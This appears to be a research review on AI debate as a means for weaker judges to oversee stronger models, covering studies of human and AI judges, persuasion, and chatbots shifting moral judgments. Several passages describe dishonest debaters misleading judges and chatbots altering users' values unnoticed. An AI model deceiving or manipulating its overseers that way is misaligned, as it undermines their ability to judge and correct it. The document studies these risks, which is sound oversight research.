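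The reply to that argument quoted the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." Suppose a story is 20 times as likely to contain this sentence if the masters are curious aliens as if they are bounty hunters. The judge should then raise her confidence in the right answer from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%. She doesn't have to trust the writer who found the sentence, because she can see that it is in the story. But the sentence proves only what the ship told its passengers. The other side could reply that the ship was lying, but would need a passage to support that.

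A debater can't prove with a quotation that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but an opponent could disprove the claim by quoting a passage that mentions them. If a capable opponent who wants to win doesn't produce such a passage, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is why their debaters needed fewer quotations per round than consultants did. In a consultancy, a claim gains no credibility from going unchallenged, because there is no opponent to challenge it.

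This protection may fail on harder questions. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about physics problems in which a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They saw little of this in debates about stories, perhaps because a disputed claim about a story usually depends on a few passages.

### Checking a claim or taking someone's word for it

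A quotation helps only if the judge compares it with the claim. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied whether judges make such checks, using AI models in every role. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved judgments by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two it had no effect.

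The researchers then examined how judges had reached their correct verdicts. In the three successful combinations, judges who heard a critic did their own checking at least 91% of the time. In the other two, judges checked less after hearing a critic, and for one judge the rate fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. That judge treated the critic's objection as testimony to summarise instead of testing it against the problem. The critics in these two combinations were also no better than the judges at recognising wrong solutions, so Elasky and colleagues cannot tell how much the lack of checking mattered by itself. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any combination.

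Human raters face the same choice, although results from AI judges are not evidence about people. Suppose one debater says that worry slows recovery and the other denies it. A rater with no medical training may only be able to decide whom to believe. If one of them shows her a trial in which informed and uninformed patients recovered equally fast, she has evidence to check, provided she can understand it.

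Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how much checking is enough when the person doing it makes mistakes. Their mathematical analysis covers a single AI advisor, not a debate, and they did not test it on people. In one example, the advisor claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and compares the relevant entries with her records. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check and accepts it after enough successful ones.

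In each round, let q be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and e the chance that she carries out the check wrongly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every botched check, so it survives a round with probability q + e(1 − q). If q is 0.5 and e is 0.05, this is 0.525, and a false claim survives five rounds at most 0.525⁵, or about 4%, of the time. But a botched check can also fail a true claim. Even if the advisor always answers well, a true claim is guaranteed to survive only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. If the organiser botches 10% of checks, she needs six rounds to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, and the guaranteed survival rate for true claims drops to 53%. Splitting a hard question into many small ones therefore works only if the small ones are easy enough to answer reliably.

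### When there is no text

Zhang and colleagues exclude statements that have no definite truth value, which may rule out the medical assistant's question. Suppose one debater claims that honesty matters more than sparing the patient a sleepless night. Without an agreed way to tell whether this is false, nobody can calculate how often a check would wrongly pass it.

Debaters can quote sources for some parts of the dispute, such as the patient's record or medical research. A debate about those parts would resemble a debate about a story, but raters who accept every quotation can still disagree about whether to mention the 2% risk.

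If the question is what the designers intended, the hospital's written instructions to them could serve as the text. Michael and colleagues point out that their debates were also partly about intentions, since judges had to choose the answer the question's author had marked correct. One debater could quote a line about keeping patients fully informed, but the other could probably find one about reassurance. The designers would hardly need a disambiguating query if the instructions settled the matter.

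When a debate is about what the rater herself wants, the closest thing to a text is the record of her earlier answers. A debater could show her that last month she wanted a patient to hear about a 1% risk. She can verify that she gave that answer, and the answer may reveal an inconsistency she wants to correct. But the earlier answer may have been the mistake, given how often people in the kidney study departed from their usual choice. If the record holds hundreds of answers, each debater could probably find one that helps its side. She might also repeat an old answer just to appear consistent.

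When the debaters have no more quotations to offer, the rater has only her own reaction to a simple case, such as whether she would want to know about the risk if she were the patient. The holiday debate also depended on such a reaction. The time it takes to get a passport is a matter of fact, but only the traveller could say whether she preferred warm beaches. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might manipulate a judge into accepting a framing of the question that leads to an answer against her interests. A developer could test for this by pairing a stronger debater with a weaker one, randomly assigning which of them argues for mentioning the risk, and showing each debate to different raters. The developer would not need an answer key, because each debater would win about half the time if the raters' answers depended only on their own views.

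## Debates on claims the judge already has a view about

Raters usually already have opinions about the claims they judge, unlike a judge who is asked how a story ends without having read it. Someone asked about the 2% risk may already be convinced that worry slows recovery, so one debater has to change her mind while the other only has to keep her from changing it. If researchers record raters' answers before the debate, they can calculate both the harmful and the beneficial revision rates.

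### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each judge read a claim, for instance that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those who feel ill. They said whether it was true and how confident they were, heard the arguments, and answered again. Experts had determined the correct answers by checking each claim against scientific articles.

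In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued over three rounds that a claim was true while another argued that it was false, and the judge could question either. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a single copy. The researchers gave the models both reliable sources and misinformation, but judges could not see any of this material. Judges also had no certified quotations like those in the debates about stories, so they had to take citations on trust.

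Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies. The final ten-point gap is as large as the one Michael and colleagues found with human debaters and stories the judges had not seen. The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate claims. The ten-point advantage was on COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims was presumably closer to four.

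Debate also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, misplaced confidence also grew among the freelancers who researched a single AI answer.

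### Keeping right answers

The accuracy figures conceal where the gain came from. Mainstream judges were right in 64.2% of sessions before the debate, and in 8.6% of sessions they went from right to wrong. Their harmful revision rate was therefore 8.6/64.2, or 13%. They finished at 71.1%, so they must have corrected 71.1 − (64.2 − 8.6) = 15.5 points of the 35.8 that were wrong at the start, a beneficial revision rate of 43%. The same calculation for every group, converted to numbers of sessions, gives:

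| Judges | Procedure | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |
| Sceptical | Debate | 23 of 134 (17%) | 38 of 82 (46%) |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 33 of 131 (25%) | 44 of 90 (49%) |

Debate did not correct more wrong answers than consultancy in either group. Its whole advantage lay in the right answers that judges kept.

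This is partly because somebody always defends the right answer in a debate, while a judge who is right and meets a wrong consultant has to defend it herself. Wrong consultants changed the minds of judges who started out right in 71 of 140 sessions. But consultants who were right changed the minds of judges who started out wrong in 62 of 83 sessions (75%), while debates corrected only 45% of judges' mistakes. A second advisor who contradicts the first protects the judge from a bad advisor but also makes a good one less persuasive.

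Whether debate or a single consultant works better therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges finished with the right answer in 83.9% of sessions with a right consultant and 37.4% of sessions with a wrong one. If the consultant is right with probability r, judges' accuracy is 0.839r + 0.374(1 − r), which reaches debate's 70.1% when r is about 0.70. This assumes that judges would treat a more reliable consultant in the same way. On a subject where an AI system is right nine times in ten, one explanation would probably help the rater more than a debate. An assistant that gives each of its two possible goals a probability of 50%, as in the hospital example, is well below the 0.70 threshold.

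The consultancies also directly measure how persuadable judges are, because the researchers assigned the consultant's side. Judges agreed with the consultant in 50% of sessions before the conversation and in 73% afterwards.

Rahman and colleagues ran the debates after the consultancies and invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and well-argued answers. Starting accuracy was almost the same in both parts, so the returning judges did not know more about the claims, but their practice and careful reading may have made them harder to mislead whatever the procedure. The test comparing how often mainstream judges gave up right answers also treats every session as independent, although each judge supplied several, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

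### Were the sceptics different?

Sceptical judges improved with both procedures, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The final difference of 4.7 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and neither is the difference in how their answers changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy also did not differ significantly between mainstream and sceptical judges (p = 0.13), so these results do not show that debate works for mainstream judges but fails for sceptics.

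When a consultant contradicted a right answer, sceptics gave it up less often than mainstream judges did (25 of 64 sessions, against 46 of 76). Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a lone AI advisor, so a second advisor would help them less. Nobody predicted this pattern, so it needs a new test.

A more basic problem is that the judges' general views hardly affected their first answers. Before hearing any arguments, sceptics were right about 61% of the time and mainstream judges about 64%. Many of the claims were on questions that an opinion about vaccines does little to answer, such as how long droplets stay in the air or whether men produce more antibodies than women. The study therefore provides less evidence than its title suggests about people whose convictions lead them to the wrong answer.

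The closest case to a judge who already has a view is one who was wrong and at least 70% confident. Debates corrected 33% of these judges' answers and consultancies corrected 42%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When judges were wrong and less than 40% confident, debates corrected 62% of their answers. Debate can apparently help more when judges suspect they may be wrong.

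### Ten scientific discoveries

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided some of these problems by giving each person only one debate or consultancy. They chose ten developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and mirror images of molecules found in living things. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. They did not have experts in each field check the statements.

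Participants said what they believed about the development in general, then chose between two specific statements. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government funded research into such flights and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two statements in three rounds of at most 100 words. Each had to stay consistent with a wider story, so the one defending the false statement had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could point to Concorde.

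The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028). Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The final figures differ by less than nine points, a gap that chance would produce about a quarter of the time with groups of this size. The debate group also started below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen even if everyone had guessed at random the second time.

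However, two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered alone before going on to discuss it. Their answers double as repetitions of the main experiment:

| What people did | Before | After | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
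| Read a debate, before discussing it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |
| Talked to a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The published gain of 16 points is the largest of three. When the three are combined, the 324 people who read a debate improved from 48.5% to 58.6% correct. This gain is smaller but better supported, because 58 people switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, and a split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

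The revision rates closely resemble those for COVID-19. Debate readers gave up 16% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. People who talked to a consultant gave up 44% and corrected 41%, so they were about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, the largest increase among people who made their judgments alone.

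The comparison also has weaknesses. Participants in the main debate condition earned about £17 an hour and those in the consultancies about £11.50, which may have affected how carefully they read. The debate group also read a finished transcript, while the consultancy participants had to think of questions for the consultant. The COVID-19 study had different weaknesses, since its debate judges were a selected group with practice. Different flaws are unlikely to produce the same pattern twice, so the finding that debate protects right answers is fairly solid.

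Discussing the debate with one another afterwards raised people's average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A developer using several raters would do better to have them read the debate and vote separately.

Developers also can't count on AI judges to stand in for people. In the main experiment, the accuracy of participants who began with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44% after a debate. But when Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold that belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. Rahman and colleagues got better results with GPT-4o judges that imitated their participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These judges were right in up to 78.5% of debates, but they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated only 66% of the time. GPT-4o without such instructions matched people 68% of the time.

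### From one question to the next

A debate would be more useful if it also changed how people answered related questions. If a debate about one complication persuades a rater that patients cope well with bad news, she should apply that idea to other complications too. Otherwise the debate will have corrected one answer but made her answers less consistent with each other.

Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who answered a question about one part of a subject, read a debate about that part, and then answered a question about another part. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, for example, the second question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate transfers to parts of a subject that were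 not debated.

The statistics do not support this conclusion. The reported p-value is 1.0 after correction for the number of tests in the study. Even without the correction, guessing alone would produce accuracy at least this far from 50% about 14% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy on the second question runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The rise from 50.6% also does not measure improvement, because the two questions were different and the second may have been easier.

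The paper also reports that final accuracy was almost identical whether people answered the debated question or a related one. But the confidence interval for that difference runs about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the benefit could have disappeared on related questions without the comparison detecting it.

Transfer may still occur. People who held the false general belief were right on 31% of the first questions and 48% of the second, as one would expect if transfer occurred, while those who held the true belief stayed at just over 70%. A researcher could test for transfer by giving a control group the second question without any debate. Detecting an eight-point benefit four times out of five would take about 600 people in each group.

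Whether the corrections last is just as uncertain. Both studies collected the second answer in the same session as the arguments, and neither retested the judges days later. Participants in the Dallas deliberative poll returned to most of their earlier opinions within ten months, though a fact about Concorde may be easier to retain than a changed view on immigration. A retest would also show whether judges who kept their right answers through the debate held them more steadily afterwards. For clarifying questions, that matters more than whether judges can repeat an answer they gave minutes earlier.

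### Choosing a winner and changing sides

In Oxford-style debates, two sides argue for and against a formal motion. These motions often concern values or policy, and in those cases nobody can calculate revision rates. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, matched the language model Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates of six turns each. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. They chose a winner, scored the quality of the arguments, and gave their stance on the motion before and after the debate.

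The model won 51.2% of the time. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on evidence, originality and how convincing it was. Its better presentation did not win it many more debates, which is mildly reassuring, although with 100 debates its true win rate could be up to ten points higher or lower.

Raters' own stances tended to move towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. A rater may have changed her mind because she recognised the better case, so that her new stance reflects the arguments. She may instead have warmed to one side and then declared it the winner. Or she may have named a winner and then adjusted her stance to match, in which case it partly reflects the order of the questionnaire.

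A developer who used a debate to decide whether the medical assistant should mention the risk would face the same ambiguity. A rater can reasonably think that the debater who argued against mentioning it performed better and still want the patient to know. The developer could ask half the raters first who argued better, and the other half first whether the assistant should mention the risk, to see how much the first answer influences the second.

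## Moral judgments after reflection and argument

Researchers can check whether moral judgments respond to the right things even without knowing which judgments are correct. Some have varied factors that should not matter, such as the order of two cases or the side an adviser happens to take, and others have varied factors that should, such as the quality of an argument.

### Philosophers asked to reflect

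If long reflection makes moral judgments more stable, the order or wording of a familiar puzzle should have little effect on professional philosophers' judgments. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated the action in two versions of the trolley problem from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In one, somebody diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. In the other, somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path or by dropping a person into its path through a trapdoor.

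A random half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. The instructions encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine the case described differently. They took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49.

People gave diverting the boxcar an average rating of 3.2 if they judged it first and 4.2 if they had just judged the other case. Among those who read about the hiker, 24% rated pushing and diverting equally bad when diverting came first, and 45% did when it came second.

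Wording had an even larger effect. Participants also imagined a disease that would kill 800 people, or a similar nuclear accident. They could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, which also saves 200 on average. Among the philosophers, 32% took the gamble when the options mentioned how many people would be saved, and 79% took it when the same options mentioned how many would die. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%.

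Neither philosophical training nor the instruction to reflect detectably reduced these effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected by order than the rest. They may still give the same answer whenever they meet the puzzle in its usual form. The study didn't test this, because nobody judged the same case twice. Reflection did change people's answers. Only 39% of those told to reflect rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But order affected both groups' answers about equally.

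One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second question of this kind, but by then preferences had moved closer to an even split. A better objection is that a minute and a half is a short time to reflect, but the philosophers had already had years to think about such cases, and 77% of them knew the trolley problem.

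### Strong and weak arguments

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tested whether time to think makes people more responsive to good arguments. They had 142 people read about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex using contraception, and then read either a strong or a weak argument in the couple's defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is a poor guide when no child can result. The weak one was that the couple's act adds to the love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who answered after two minutes, but not among those who answered at once.

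This result has not held up, which is unfortunate for developers, because a short pause would have protected raters from bad arguments while leaving them open to good ones. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two larger replications with Czech students. In one, with 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a difference. In the other, with 717, the strong argument was slightly more persuasive, but equally so with and without the two minutes to think. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two further unsuccessful attempts to reproduce results from the 2012 paper. At least one concerned a different experiment, in which people solved trick questions before judging dilemmas.

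Incest may be a poor subject for this test, since few people will approve of it whatever the argument. The test also requires someone to decide which argument is strong. A participant could reasonably reject the argument about evolution because she thinks incest damages families even when nobody becomes pregnant. She would then seem unresponsive to good reasons, even though she had a good reason for rejecting the argument.

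Other instructions to reflect do change what people consider. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments in which people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral norms than people who relied on intuition, regardless of how long they took. The effect on attention to consequences varied between experiments. Perhaps norms are easier to put into words, like the features that jam tasters mentioned when they had to explain their ratings. If so, asking raters to reflect on the 2% risk would favour "patients have a right to know" over a vaguer sense that this patient has heard enough.

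### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to test whether people recognise their own moral views. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper came off the page and stuck to the clipboard, exposing altered statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

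Participants noticed about 47% of the reversals, including some they mentioned only when the researchers questioned them afterwards. Psychologists call the failure to notice such reversals choice blindness. Most participants (69%) missed at least one, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Even when people had chosen the end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals.

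Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the false answers last. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, participants rated political proposals on a tablet, and the software moved two of their answers to the other side of a 100-point scale. Participants accepted about half of these changes as their own answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week:

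| Type of answer | On the opposite side after a few minutes (first, second experiment) | On the opposite side after a week (first, second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Reversed, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Left alone | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

The table exaggerates the trick's effect, because people tended to accept reversals of views they were unsure about, and such views change more easily anyway. Comparing all the reversed answers with all those left alone is fairer, since the software chose at random which to reverse. On that comparison, the trick moved answers about 12 or 13 points towards the false rating within minutes. About 5 points of this shift remained after a week in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

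Half the participants had to give reasons for the answers on the screen, while the others only confirmed them. In the combined data, accepting a reversal moved people's answers by about 30 points if they had given reasons and 20 if they had not. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. But people who gave reasons corrected slightly more of the reversals, so the ones they accepted may have concerned views they held less firmly. Across all the reversed answers, both accepted and corrected, giving reasons made no significant difference.

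An answer can therefore be stable even though somebody else supplied it. If a rater clicks "leave it out" by mistake and the form then asks her to justify her choice, she may come to believe in that answer, and a second survey a week later would appear to confirm it. Asking for reasons also gives her a chance to notice the mistake. It would be safer to ask the question again on a blank form before showing her the earlier answer.

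### Moral advice from chatbots

An AI system can change people's moral judgments just by giving advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The chatbot argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, depending on how the question was phrased. The researchers showed each participant one of these answers and then asked them to judge a trolley case. When the case involved pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63% approved after advice in favour and 25% after advice against. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

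The analysis covers 767 of the 1,851 people recruited, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not later identify the adviser and its advice. People who remember advice may be more likely to follow it, so the effect on a typical reader was probably smaller.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up, with data from May 2023, in which half of the answers omitted ChatGPT's reasons. With the reasons, 70% of people approved of pushing after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without them, the figures were 77% and 23%. People who followed the advice rated it as more plausible when it came with reasons, but the reasons did not increase its influence. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any way out of it. Explanations did add to the AI system's influence in the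 news headline experiment, perhaps because a reason matters more when it appears to supply a fact.

ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, and its successors are far more capable, so these studies are now mainly of historical interest. More recent experiments let people converse with a chatbot. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed 130 people ChatGPT's arguments against the judgments they had just made. About 32% reversed their judgment on diverting the trolley and 37% on pushing a man off a footbridge. No comparison group answered twice without the arguments, but in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study only 14% of similar judgments were reversed over a week. People who had been less confident at first were more likely to reverse their judgment, while their general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

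The clearest evidence about lasting influence comes from an experiment in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026). In it, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from overall welfare.

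The researchers scored these two tendencies separately, using some dilemmas in which harming a person does more good than harm and others in which it does not. If someone rejects the harmful act in a proportion p of the first kind and a proportion q of the second, her score for attention to welfare is U = q − p, and her score for following rules is D = p/(1 − U). For example, if she rejects it in 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second, U is 0.4 and D is about 0.83.

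Each chatbot raised the score that matched its own principles and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-following and 0.98 in attention to welfare. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so about 60% to 75% of the influence remained. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Participants might also have remembered some of their answers, as the dilemmas were the same each time. But in a second experiment the change extended to opinions about social and political policies, which memory alone can't easily explain. In either case, participants' later answers depended partly on which chatbot they happened to get.

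In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that the same people could become stricter about some acts and more lenient about others after talking to a chatbot. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. The low ratings rose on average from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later, while the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed only in neutral terms hardly changed. Because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, and the chatbot always pushed them that way, drift could explain some of the change. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out, but choosing the direction at random would have been a better test. Participants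 found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

A chatbot's moral advice can also change when its developer updates it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that a later version of ChatGPT gave more weight to overall welfare than an earlier one when advising on two well-known dilemmas. If raters consult such a system about the 2% risk, their answers could shift after an update even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

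### What would make the new answer better

People who changed their minds about a moral question after talking to a chatbot might say that they now see it more clearly. To tell whether they are right without an answer key, we need some account of what makes one moral judgment better than another. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of account, based either on how well a person's judgments fit together or on what she would want if she knew more.

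John Rawls developed a method of moral reflection in a 1951 paper and in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she made confidently and in good conditions. She sets aside any she made hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stood to gain from the outcome. She then looks for principles that explain the rest. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until her principles and judgments agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

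A rater might begin with the principle that the assistant should mention every risk above 1%. She then considers a man waking from surgery and is sure that the assistant should not list his risks then. She could give up that judgment, but she instead changes the principle so that the assistant should mention a risk whenever the patient still has a decision to make. The new principle also applies to the 2% risk, and if she disagrees with the result, she has to revise either the principle or her judgment again. In a wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

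This process should make her answers more consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Richard Brandt objected that judgments with no credibility of their own do not gain any by fitting together. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. The order in which a person considers the cases could determine which judgments she starts with and therefore which principles she adopts. In an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 62% of philosophers endorsed a well-known principle about harm after seeing trolley cases in one order, and 46% after seeing them in the other. The later study did not reproduce that difference, so it is uncertain how often order affects principles as well as verdicts.

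Brandt preferred the second kind of account. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. A rater who wants the assistant to stay silent because she thinks the complication is untreatable may lose that desire when she learns that it can be treated.

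In 1986 Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. This change to Brandt's account matters because an informed person's needs may differ from those of her actual self. An expert on the operation doesn't need an explanation of its risks, but she may still want her less informed self to receive one.

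These accounts explain why background information might improve an answer as well as change it. They also resemble the "full-consideration" attitude that deliberative polls try to approximate. But full information may not lead to a single point of view. In a 1994 paper, David Sobel argued that some ways of life can be known properly only by living them, and that a person cannot combine all that knowledge. Someone who knows every alternative can't fully appreciate the life of an Amish person who has never known any. If she experiences the two lives one after the other, the first will affect how she experiences the second. If she forgets the first before starting the second, she needs some way to compare them afterwards.

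Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that acquiring so much information would also change a person's character. The informed adviser might care about things the original person does not, and it would then be unclear why the adviser's preferences should determine what is good for that person.

The question about the 2% risk has a smaller version of the same problem. To compare the two policies fully, the rater would have to know what it is like to lie awake worrying about the complication and to feel calm because nobody has mentioned it. Once she knows about the risk, she can no longer experience that calm as the patient would. She can imagine it or remember a similar occasion, which is probably good enough for most decisions. But somebody has to choose what she imagines or remembers, and that choice can affect her answer.

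Joe Carlsmith generalises the difficulty in his essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Suppose that what a person truly values is whatever she would value after some ideal process of reflection. There are many such processes, which differ in things such as what she reads, whom she talks to, how long she takes and how much she changes. If they lead to different values, she needs a reason to prefer one. She cannot appeal to her ideal values, because each process produces its own. On Carlsmith's view, she can still learn a great deal by reflecting, but at some point she has to choose which kind of reflection to trust, and that choice already expresses her values.

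In a 2019 research agenda on learning human preferences, Stuart Armstrong proposed relying mainly on short hypothetical questions. The system would describe a situation in a few sentences and record the person's reaction, without first presenting a long series of arguments. A long conversation gives the system more opportunities to change what she wants, and after enough changes it would be learning preferences it had produced itself. But short questions are also sensitive to wording. The philosophers' choices about the disease depended on a few words, and a one-sentence recommendation from ChatGPT was as influential as a full argument. Short questions limit how far a conversation can change a person, but they don't establish which first reaction should count when different wordings produce different reactions.

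### The same two arguments in opposite orders

In principle, a rater could settle on either of two stable answers depending on which of two arguments she hears first. Suppose her view on mentioning the 2% risk is scored from −1 (certainly leave it out) to 1 (certainly mention it), and she starts at 0. One argument appeals to the patient's right to know, the other to the harm of needless fear. Each moves her view 0.5 toward its side, unless she already leans the other way. If she does, she looks for flaws, and the argument moves her only 0.2.

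The order in which she hears the same two arguments changes her answer. If she hears about the right to know first, she goes to 0.5, and the argument about fear brings her back only to 0.3, so she answers "mention it". If she hears about fear first, she goes to −0.5 and returns only to −0.3, so she answers "leave it out".

The answer also stays the same when the developer checks it. Suppose the rater is at 0.3 and hears both arguments again a week later. In the original order she goes to 0.8, then back to 0.6. In the opposite order she goes to 0.1, then up to 0.6. A rater at −0.3 ends at −0.6 in either order. Both raters would pass a test-retest check and grow more certain with every repetition, even though the order of the first two arguments determined all their later answers.

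The order would not matter if she treated the arguments as independent pieces of evidence with fixed weights. Suppose the first argument multiplies the odds in favour of "mention it" by 4 and the second divides them by 3. Starting from even odds, she ends at 4 to 3 whichever she hears first, because multiplication gives the same result in any order. Real raters probably fall between these two models. The step sizes of 0.5 and 0.2 are invented, and no experiment has shown how often two balanced arguments produce lasting opposite answers about a question like this.

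### Counting only what survives

The best reply is that a developer can measure path dependence and discount the answers it affects. Different raters should hear the arguments in different random orders, and the developer should rely only on answers that don't depend on the order. Reversing the order for the same rater a week later would not be enough, because the rater in the example above would give the same answer again and appear to have passed the test.

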